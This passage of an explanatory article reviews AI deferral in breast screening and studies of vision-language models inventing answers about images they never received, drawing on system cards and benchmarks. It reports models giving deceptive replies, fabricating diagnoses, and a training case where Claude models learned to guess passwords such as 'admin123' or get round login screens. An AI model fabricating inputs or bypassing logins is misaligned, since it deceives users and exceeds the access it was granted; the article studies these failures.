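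The researchers then gave the method an unfair advantage by letting it defer in up to ten separate score ranges and choose those ranges using the test cases themselves. It still gained almost nothing on those two systems, so no rule based on their scores alone could have helped much. A clinic could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

People also tend to struggle with the same images as the AI. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether there was an animal in photographs from wildlife cameras. An AI had deferred on all of these photographs. When people didn't see the AI's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about the same as guessing. In ordinary labelling of such pictures, individual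 volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time. People can therefore be much less accurate on the cases an AI passes to them than they are on average.

Some scans don't show enough for any reader to settle the question. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) revisited the scans of 119 women who had been cleared at screening and developed cancer before the next round. Radiologists found no visible sign of cancer in the scans of 82 of these women. Deferring those scans to a better reader would not have helped, although another kind of test might have.

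### How being told "the model defers" changes decisions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether clinicians decide the same way after an AI defers as they do without one. They gave 259 clinicians written cases, each with a chest X-ray, of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of the three. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI, then six more with an AI that either showed all its predictions or replaced the unreliable ones with the message "the model defers to you".

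The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was unreliable.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the AI deferred, clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as usual, but they still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The predictions that the AI did show may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools at work and by 13 among the rest, but the groups also differed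 in age and training.

In the worked example, the radiologist missed 8 of the 28 cancers in the middle ranges. If the message "the model defers to you" increased misses by about a third, as in this experiment, the radiologist would miss about 11. The combined system would then no longer find more cancers than the radiologist alone, since both would miss 13 in all, but it would still reduce reading time and needless recalls.

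Bondi and colleagues found the opposite effect. Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked harder. Showing them the AI's uncertain prediction as well removed most of the gain. One difference is that each photograph involved a single question, so people couldn't infer anything from which of several predictions the AI had left out. Either result may not carry over to other settings, so designers need to test the message on its intended users.

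### Automation bias and scans marked normal

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms, probably far more often than in a working product.

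PRAIM's alert reduces this risk because radiologists see it only after making their own judgement. They rejected about half of the alerts. They see the "normal" tag before they open the scan, so it lacks this protection. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. Tagged scans are probably easier to read, so the tag may not account for all the difference.

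The published counts give mixed evidence on whether the tag made radiologists less careful. Among women with tagged scans, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one reader used the software (20 in 154,891) and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did (25 in 107,164). But they recalled slightly more of the tagged women when using the software, which doesn't suggest they were skipping the scans. With so few cancers and no randomisation, the lower detection rate could have other causes.

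Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Those 20 cancers would have been missed, but the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read, but their reading time would have fallen by only about 43%, estimated from average reading times, because the remaining scans take longer. They would then read only doubtful cases, and PRAIM doesn't show how that would affect their accuracy.

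### A randomised trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, so the AI never cleared anyone by itself.

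*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but the difference is too small to show that it was better. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so we can't separate the benefit of the marks from that of the sorting. The trial tested only one system in one country.

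### Scans that need repeating

A blurred or badly positioned mammogram needs retaking, which screening services call a technical recall. Sending the original scan to a more skilled reader may not help. The large studies provide little evidence on whether AI can recognise such scans. For example, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) studied women screened in north-east Scotland but excluded 175 technical recalls, 1% of those who attended.

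The software in that study, called Mia, also left 1,260 examinations unread, about 10% of those that could have been included, because they fell outside its intended use. To qualify, an examination had to contain exactly one image of each of the four standard views. The rest went through ordinary double reading. The study estimated that the best-performing combinations of AI and human reading could cut the workload by about a third, but this applies only to women whose examinations qualified.

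A poor image can still get a low cancer score. For example, if the X-ray missed part of the breast, the visible part may look healthy. A screening programme therefore needs to check image quality separately before the software tags any scan as normal, and should repeat the X-ray if the image fails.

Changes in equipment can also shift the scores of good images. De Vries and colleagues therefore paused updates to the X-ray machines during their study. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when Google's software ran at 12 British sites, the scores shifted enough that the cut-offs needed resetting. A robot that relies on calibration from another building faces the same problem.

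### Scores and sentences

All these systems give each scan a score. A hospital can compare the scores with later diagnoses, choose a cut-off that leaves few cancers below it, and move the cut-off if the scores shift. A chat model might instead write that it sees no clear abnormality but can't exclude a small lesion. A hospital can't tell from that sentence whether the case belongs with the 57% that a radiologist can read quickly or with those that need a closer look, and the model may phrase the same doubt differently next time. Chat models can also invent findings when no scan is attached.

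Fluent wording may make automation bias worse too. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

A developer could ask the chat model for a numerical rating along with its answer. CoDoC could use such ratings, because it needs only a score, a human opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. But the ratings have to differ between the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Madhusudhan and colleagues got weak self-ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on exam-style image questions. With ratings that weak, a deferral rule would either leave many unanswerable questions to the model or defer many it could have answered.

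## Laboratories' tests with the image removed

The simplest way to make a question about an image unanswerable is to delete the image. This avoids the kind of disagreement seen in VizWiz, where the crowd workers who labelled the data often differed over whether a poor photograph showed enough. OpenAI built a test this way from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. It sent the questions without the charts and counted the replies that attempted an answer.

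Suppose a model is asked how many lines the upper left panel of a chart contains, but it receives no chart. It should say that the chart is missing. If it answers "4", it has produced a mirage, an answer that treats a missing, blank or wrong image as if it were the evidence. A model's mirage rate is the share of such inputs on which it does this. The term comes from a study of medical questions, which the next section covers.

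OpenAI's published tables don't show how often models wrongly decline to answer the same questions when the charts are included, so a low mirage rate could partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. The test also doesn't separate models that failed to detect the missing chart from models that detected that it was missing and answered anyway.

### Rewarding a model for admitting that it can't do the task

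OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested the model, reports results on questions whose charts were missing. The older reasoning model o3 answered 87% of them, and GPT-5 answered 9%.

OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour partly to reinforcement learning. If a grader can't tell a real solution from a convincing fake, both earn the same reward, and training makes fakes more likely. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 partly on tasks it could not fully complete and rewarded it for admitting this. In some coding tasks, the model lacked network access or necessary hardware. In other tasks, a web browsing tool was switched off or returned error codes. In a third group, researchers removed something important from the user's request, such as the image the user asked about.

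| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Charts removed: deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tool broken: deceptive replies | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks: deceptive replies | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench: unanswerable questions declined | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks, and GPT-5 improved greatly on all of them. It gained only nine percentage points on AbstentionBench, a separate collection of vague, badly posed or unanswerable questions that resembles the training tasks less. GPT-5 may have learned to recognise certain kinds of missing input more than it learned to judge whether it had enough evidence. That would fit its low abstention rate under an ordinary prompt in Madhusudhan and colleagues' test, where most unanswerable questions still came with an image.

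A model can also learn the opposite lesson from impossible tasks if the reward is wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an example from Mythos 5.1's training. A small share of the computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. Training favoured attempts in which the model guessed common passwords such as "admin123" or found a way round the login.

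Anthropic then tested its models on login screens in environments that hadn't had this fault. Every production Claude model tried to obtain or guess credentials in every run. The company temporarily removed about half of its computer-use environments from future training and added tasks that discourage such workarounds. A missing password differs from a missing chart, but in both cases the model learns whichever response is rewarded. A later section covers experiments that train models on blank images.

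### The setback in GPT-5.2

Four months after GPT-5, the results became much worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.1. It splits the chart test into two versions, one with strict rules about the form of the reply, such as "Only output an integer", and one with lenient rules.

| Deceptive replies | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
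|---|---|---|
| Charts removed, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Charts removed, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Browsing tool broken | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real traffic before release | 7.7% | 1.6% |

Under strict rules, GPT-5.2 did about as badly as o3. GPT-5.1's rate was also far above the 9% reported for GPT-5, but the newer table has no figure for GPT-5, so some of that increase may come from changes to the test.

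OpenAI concluded that the strict rules were partly responsible, because the model tended to follow the format when it had to choose between that and abstaining. The figures allow a rough check of this explanation. GPT-5.1's rate was almost the same under both sets of rules, while GPT-5.2's was 34.8 points higher under the strict ones, so the sensitivity to format is new in GPT-5.2.

The format doesn't account for the whole increase, however. The rate rose by 54.5 points under strict rules and by 19.9 points, a little over a third as much, under lenient ones. The format could explain more of the increase if the "lenient" prompts still put some pressure on the model to give a short answer, but the card doesn't define "lenient".

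The broken browsing tool caused no such setback, possibly because a broken tool returns an error message that the model can repeat to the user, while a missing chart produces no message. The coding test included a case closer to receiving the wrong image, in which the task didn't match the code supplied. GPT-5.2 often tried to write the missing program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model was attempting the task, not pretending to have finished it.

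Deception in real traffic fell sharply over the same period. The two results are compatible because few conversations are likely to involve a missing image. If one conversation in 1,000 did, a rise in the mirage rate from 34.3% to 88.8% would add 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. A developer who monitors only typical conversations could easily miss that rise.

### The same test on photographs of rooms

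Researchers outside the laboratories can run this kind of test too, because they need only an existing benchmark with its images left out. For *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs that show one scene from two positions. The questions ask how many objects of a given kind there are, whether the two views are consistent, or which of two objects is closer to a third. The researchers also gave the questions to four open models without the photographs and counted explicit refusals.

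| Model | Counting (700 questions) | Consistency (300) | Distance (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 refused | 300 refused | 293 refused |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the models never mentioned that the photographs were missing. Each prompt begins by referring to "these two images", so the models had to contradict the user to reply correctly.

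Gemma refused 593 of the 600 questions about consistency and distance but only 3% of the counting questions. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. All three kinds of prompt specify a format for the reply, and Gemma broke that format in its 593 refusals. But only the counting prompt also forbids an explanation, asking for "only one integer and no explanation".

This fits OpenAI's account of GPT-5.2, but the counting questions also differ from the others in subject. Gemma may be more likely to guess a number than to guess which object is closer. To separate the two possible causes, a tester could swap the output rules, allowing explanations on the counting questions and forbidding them on the others.

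Gemma's refusals lowered its accuracy scores on the benchmark. Without photographs, it scored 0% on consistency and 1.7% on distance. The other three models scored 50% on consistency, which is chance level, and between 55% and 64% on distance. LLaVA-OneVision-2 scored 50% on consistency by answering "yes" every time, as it did with the photographs.

Qwen3-VL had the highest of those distance scores, at 63.7%, perhaps because the names of the objects give clues. A lamp, for example, is more likely to be near a desk than near a bathtub. Under the decision rule from the first section, if a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, such a guess has an expected score of 0.637 − 0.363 = 0.274, which is better than abstaining.

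Asking for the photographs is better than guessing. With them, Qwen3-VL was right 85.3% of the time. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 subtracted for the inconvenience to the user, as in the carton example, asking is worth 0.853 − 0.147 − 0.1 = 0.606, more than twice as much as guessing. If the penalty is 4, asking is still worth 0.165, while guessing is worth −0.815. These figures assume that the user has the photographs and can send them. A missing file is usually the easiest kind of insufficiency to fix, so a model should rarely guess instead of asking for it.

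### When the format has no room for "cannot tell"

Prompts that require a single integer usually come from software. A program sends a chart, reads the number in the reply and stores it in a table, often without anyone looking. If a research group processed 1,000 charts this way and 20 failed to upload, the table would contain about 18 invented numbers at GPT-5.2's mirage rate under strict rules. Nothing in the table would distinguish them from the 980 numbers that the model read from charts.

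The model has several possible replies to a request whose chart is missing.

| Reply | What the program probably does | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stores it as a reading | Probably nobody |
| 0 or −1, chosen by the model | Stores it as a reading | Perhaps someone who later checks for odd values |
| "No chart was attached" | Rejects the reply and records an error | The developer |
| A code that the developer set aside for this case | Marks the entry as missing and continues | The developer |

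If the developer has provided a code for missing values, the model should use it. If not, it should break the format and briefly state what is missing. This may cause an error that stops the program and disrupts a large job, but the developer can find the cause and send the chart again, whereas an invented number may never be noticed. A zero is little better because it could be mistaken for a real count, and a −1 would distort an average if nobody had agreed what it meant.

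"Only output an integer" is most naturally an instruction about how to present an answer, and is not a request to invent a reading. The developer who wrote it presumably assumed that the chart would arrive. There is still a case for obeying the format, since the instruction is explicit and a model that ignores instructions whenever it sees a reason to is hard to build on. OpenAI treats how strictly to prioritise instructions as unresolved. If the prompt explicitly asks for a best guess when the chart is missing, a number is the right reply.

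### What a developer should provide

As a first safeguard, the program can check that a request includes an image, and that the file isn't empty or a single colour, before sending it to the model. This almost always catches failed uploads, but it doesn't catch photographs of the wrong thing or charts that lack the answer.

When a program reads the reply, the format needs an option for "cannot tell". The simplest format asks for an integer or the word NONE. A more useful one has two fields, one for the answer, which may be empty, and one for the reason it is empty, such as a missing, wrong or unreadable image, or a detail that the image doesn't show. Depending on the reason, the program can then send the file again, ask the user for a better photograph or pass the question to a person. Some software enforces a format by blocking every word that would violate it, and the model then can't abstain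 unless the format includes a way to do so.

Automatic retries can undo a correct refusal. Many programs send a question again if the reply isn't in the required form, which makes sense for a stray comma but not for a missing chart. GPT-5.1 answered 34.3% of the chartless questions under strict rules. If each attempt were independent, the chance of getting a number within five attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.343)^5 = 0.88,

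which is about the same as GPT-5.2's rate on a single attempt. Real attempts at the same question are probably not independent, so the increase would be smaller. Even so, a program should treat a reply that an image is missing as a result and stop asking.

A model given a way to decline may not use it. GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the questions under lenient rules. A model can also decline too often. When Wu and colleagues invited a model to abstain, it declined more than half of the answerable questions. The developer should therefore test the exact prompt the program will use, on past requests both with and without their images. If the model gives no invented answers to 200 requests without images, its true mirage rate on similar requests is probably below 1.5%. Running the same requests with their images shows how often the model declines questions it could have answered.

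### OpenAI's later system cards

The deception tests in the next two major cards don't include questions about missing charts. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, OpenAI took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and estimated how often these replies were deceptive. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to catch large deteriorations. As the earlier calculation shows, a change confined to missing images could be too small to appear in them.

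In the same card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 asked for additional context much less often than GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. It lists this as one of GPT-5.4's main weaknesses when information may be missing. The result gives some reason for concern, but HealthBench's questions are not about deleted images, so it is only indirect evidence about mirages.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) uses the same method with conversations from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 had higher rates in some categories of deception and lower rates in others. Invented facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. Neither card shows whether the setback in GPT-5.2 lasted.

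### Anthropic's test for invented inputs

Anthropic calls the equivalent failure input hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with two sets of 500 prompts. The prompts in one set require a tool the model doesn't have, such as one for running code or searching a database. Those in the other refer to missing material, such as an attachment that isn't there or a template with unfilled blanks.

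*Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) gives results for two models. Anthropic published the share of replies without a hallucination, and the table below shows the share with one.

| Invented input | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool not available | 15.2% | 10.5% |
| Attachment or other material missing | 6.2% | 8.2% |

The two-point difference in the second row is small enough to be due to chance if each model answered 500 prompts once. The article describes the results as hallucination rates of around 90%, which reverses their meaning. Anthropic's labels may have contributed to such confusion. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* points out that a hallucination chart in the Mythos Preview card has a caption suggesting that higher scores are worse, while the chart's title and context suggest the opposite.

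These rates are far below GPT-5.2's 54% and 88.8%, but they don't show that Claude is better at noticing missing images. Anthropic's prompts cover many kinds of missing material, while OpenAI's are all questions about charts, some with strict output rules. A fair comparison would give both companies' models the same prompts and rules.

In more recent cards, Anthropic measures input hallucination as part of a broad audit. One AI model sets up simulated situations and talks to the model under test, and another scores the conversations on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Input hallucination means inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages. This includes both describing a file that never arrived and misreporting one that did.

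Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model did better on this measure than Sonnet 4.6. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers about 4,100 audit sessions, in which Mythos 5.1 invented inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models. Both cards chart the scores but give no rates in the text.

The scores would be hard to convert into a mirage rate anyway, because the judge normally scores every conversation on every behaviour, including conversations in which nothing was missing. The average therefore depends heavily on the choice of situations. Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models. If the method has changed between cards, only scores from the same card can be compared. This happened with Sonnet 5, when a new model became the investigator.

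The September card also includes separate honesty tests, some of which use difficult factual questions without web access. Mythos 5.1 abstained on these questions less often than Mythos 5, although it also invented inputs less often in the audit. A developer therefore can't rely on how often a model answers "I don't know" to factual questions to judge whether it notices a missing file.

Later in September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the best overall audit scores of any model the company had tested. The audit now covers more impossible tasks, which should make it more relevant to missing inputs. But the announcement gives no separate figure for input hallucination, and a model could raise its overall score by taking fewer reckless actions while still describing attachments it never received.

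## Medical questions asked with no scan attached

The term "mirage" comes from *Mirage*, a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (March 2026). The study distinguishes mirages from ordinary hallucination, such as an invented citation in an otherwise sound essay, because in a mirage the whole answer rests on an image the model never received. A mirage can still be correct. If someone asks whether a missing chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung and the model says no, it will usually be right, because most chest X-rays don't show one.

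### Two hundred questions without images

The researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, to measure mirage rates. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, with subjects ranging from chest X-rays and skin lesions to licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. They sent each question with no image, no system prompt and no warning that anything was missing. If a question could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

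GPT-5 judged the replies. It counted a reply as a mirage only if the reply neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty, so the rates exclude replies that invented image details but hedged. The tested models, which included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time on average.

The researchers then added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as evaluations commonly do. Most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The models may have invented visual evidence more often because the instruction implies that an image is there.

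The study found high rates for every model, including GPT-5, although OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 answered only 9% of questions about missing charts. The two tests use different questions and scoring, but the gap fits the earlier suggestion that GPT-5 had learned to recognise some kinds of missing input better than others.

The models invented specific details, which varied from model to model. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd and transcribed a missing handwritten note as a reminder to check the expiry date on the milk.

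Models were more likely to admit that the image was missing when used through the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. But when the message stated that it had one attachment, the rate at which models in the apps failed to admit the image was missing rose to a similar level. A failed upload can create the same situation, with a program reporting an attachment that never arrived.

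Like OpenAI's chart test, Phantom-0 contains only unanswerable questions, so it can't measure false abstention.

### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro, with no image attached, to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing (ECG), a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease. The frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

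This experiment covers one model and one prompt. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", and both encourage the model to name a disease. The skew may arise because people tend to photograph a mole when they are worried about it, and medical publications show more diseased tissue than healthy tissue. The model may have learned that an image someone asks about usually shows a problem.

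Models can also err in the other direction, answering as if the patient were healthy when there is no scan. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models yes-or-no questions about whether an X-ray showed a named finding. The finding was present in about 60% of the original X-rays. When the researchers removed the X-rays, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions, MedGemma-1.5-4B to 8.1% and Mistral-Small-4 to 1.6%. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the question and the model.

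An invented melanoma may frighten someone and take up an urgent appointment, while an invented normal result, like the clear chest X-ray that GPT-5 reported in one Phantom-0 example, may persuade someone with pneumonia to stay at home. As with a missing chart, the assistant should say that no scan arrived and ask for it.

### The mirage score

The study then measured how well models do on standard image benchmarks when the images are missing. For one model on one benchmark,

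mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, without seeing the images. With the images it scored 61.5%, so its mirage score is 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or 71%.

Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share kept ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

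The mirage score measures how much of a benchmark a model can answer from the text. The models had no permitted way to decline, because the multiple-choice prompts required that the model "MUST select exactly one answer" and the radiology prompt allowed only yes or no. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model would bluff in conversation. Phantom-0 measures whether a model invents an image when it is free to say that none arrived.

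The ratio also counts lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that guesses at random without images and scores 80% with them has a mirage score of 62.5%, although it got no information from the text. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that InternVL2-2B scored 31.7% with images and 21.9% without them on PMC-VQA, a medical test with four options per question. Its mirage score is 69%, even though its accuracy without images is below the 25% expected from random choice. A low score with images raises the ratio, as does a high score without them, so both accuracies should appear beside it.

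Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on two medical tests. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has harder clinical questions, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. These results give mirage scores of 47% and 49%, well below the reported average, though the counts come from a later part of the study and may reflect a separate run.

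### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The study's best-known result involves ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. *ReXVQA* (2025) compared AI models with three radiology residents on 200 cases. Google's medical model MedGemma scored 83.84% and the best resident scored 77.27%. Pal, Lee and colleagues, who wrote the paper, presented this as AI surpassing expert readers.

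Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, with 3 billion parameters and no ability to accept images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it scored higher than every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations of what the X-rays supposedly showed, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The original language model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it probably hadn't already seen the questions.

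A model that receives only text must have learned how the questions were written, since it had no X-rays to learn from. GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the options from radiologists' reports, and one model writing hundreds of thousands of questions is likely to leave patterns. For instance, the right option may tend to use the cautious wording of a report, while the invented wrong ones sound more definite. General medical knowledge helps too. More than a third of the questions are about which finding is absent, and a rare disease is a good guess because most patients don't have it.

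The residents couldn't study 100,000 examples of GPT-4o's habits, so the comparison with them is weak evidence of skill in radiology. Given a new patient's X-ray and an ordinary question about it, the text-only model could only guess from what is common. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* that "something is deeply wrong" when a model reaches the top rank this way. The result mainly shows a flaw in the benchmark. It also removes the support for the earlier claim about MedGemma, because a model can outscore the residents without vision, but it doesn't show that MedGemma ignored the X-rays.

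Lotfinia and colleagues show how the choice of questions can produce such a result. They gave a text-only version of MedGemma 452 questions about findings that were present in every case. It scored 91.8% because it nearly always answers "yes". On 1,400 questions where the finding was present a little under half the time, it scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% it would have got by always answering "no".

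Two board-certified radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The models and questions differed from those in ReXVQA, but the radiologists were clearly ahead once the wording no longer favoured one answer.

### Why a warning lowered the score

Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks with the images removed. In one condition, they didn't mention the removal. In the other, they said the image had been removed and told the model to give its best guess and a reason. The questions contained the same information in both conditions, so a model that just picks the most likely answer should do equally well in each.

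GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions in 30 subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in five, which is too uneven a split to be chance.

The researchers suggest that the model works in two ways. After the warning, it reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. Without it, the model treats the question as an ordinary test item, imagines an image that fits, and draws on patterns it learned in training, some of which may come from the benchmark itself. They also found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, as one would expect if the model had learned something about that particular test.

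But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the warning. The added text also asked for a written reason, and it conflicted with the original instruction to answer from the image. Either could have lowered the score. The model may also have declined to answer some questions once it was told the image was missing, and those would count as wrong. A version that announced the missing image and changed nothing else would be more informative. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism rather than observed it.

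Whatever the cause, the drop matters to people who build benchmarks. To find questions that don't need the image, they often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, but this method finds too few. MMMU-Pro's designers had removed questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the remaining 1,730 (48%) correctly without images.

### How B-Clean works

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for making existing benchmarks depend on the images. It has three main steps:

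1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Run all the models on the remaining questions with the images.

B-Clean has an optional step that trains a text-only model on the deleted questions, then removes any remaining questions the model can answer. The researchers skipped this step when they applied B-Clean to three benchmarks.

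| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before cleaning | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions after cleaning | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| Right without images: GPT-5.1 | 456 | 877 | 829 |
| Right without images: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 468 | 984 | 858 |
| Right without images: Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 758 | 772 |
| GPT-5.1 with images, before and after | 61.5%, 15.4% | 65.5%, 41.1% | 76.0%, 67.1% |
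| Gemini 2.5 Pro with images, before and after | 63.5%, 22.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with images, before and after | 68.8%, 23.2% | 77.8%, 52.3% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

Cleaning MicroVQA would lower scores even if the models read images well, partly because it removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck along with those that give away their answers. GPT-5.1's fall from 61.5% to 15.4% therefore doesn't prove that it can hardly read images.

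Suppose the text of each five-option question in a benchmark gives no clue to the answer, and three models guess at random. The chance that all three get a given question wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. B-Clean would then delete about half of the questions, even though none of them was flawed.

Luck seems to have played a large part on MicroVQA. If the models' correct answers without images had been independent of one another, about 219 questions would have survived, and 240 did, so the models showed little tendency to succeed on the same questions. This could happen if the wording usually let each model rule out a few options and guess among the rest. On MMMU-Pro, the same calculation predicts that 251 questions would survive, but 428 did, so there the models did tend to succeed on the same questions.

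Deleting questions that a model answered from prior knowledge also lowers its score. Suppose a model spots the decisive detail in half of the images and otherwise guesses from its knowledge of what is likely, which gives the right answer 44% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.44, or 72%. Deleting the questions that prior knowledge answers correctly leaves only wrong guesses, so accuracy drops to 50% even though the model reads images as well as before.

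This selection helps explain how GPT-5.1 could score 15.4% on questions with five options, below the 20% expected from random guessing. When the image doesn't help, GPT-5.1 will probably repeat the wrong answer that kept the question in the set.

B-Clean also deletes questions for which a model did need the image. With images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the MicroVQA questions correctly, and B-Clean deleted all but 37 of them. Since GPT-5.1 had answered only 456 questions correctly without images, at least 148 of the 604 deleted questions were ones it got right only with the image. B-Clean deleted these because a Gemini model had answered them correctly without the image. The cleaned set therefore excludes at least four-fifths of the questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image and right with it.

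Asadi and colleagues warn that the results apply only to the models in the comparison. Adding a fourth model that guessed at random would remove about a fifth of the 240 remaining questions. A new model left out of the cleaning would have an unfair advantage, because the set could still include questions it can answer from the text alone.

Model rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign that text clues had inflated the original scores. But Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The models that swapped second and third place differed by about ten questions on one cleaned benchmark and five on the other, which could easily be chance.

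### Whether models use the images they receive

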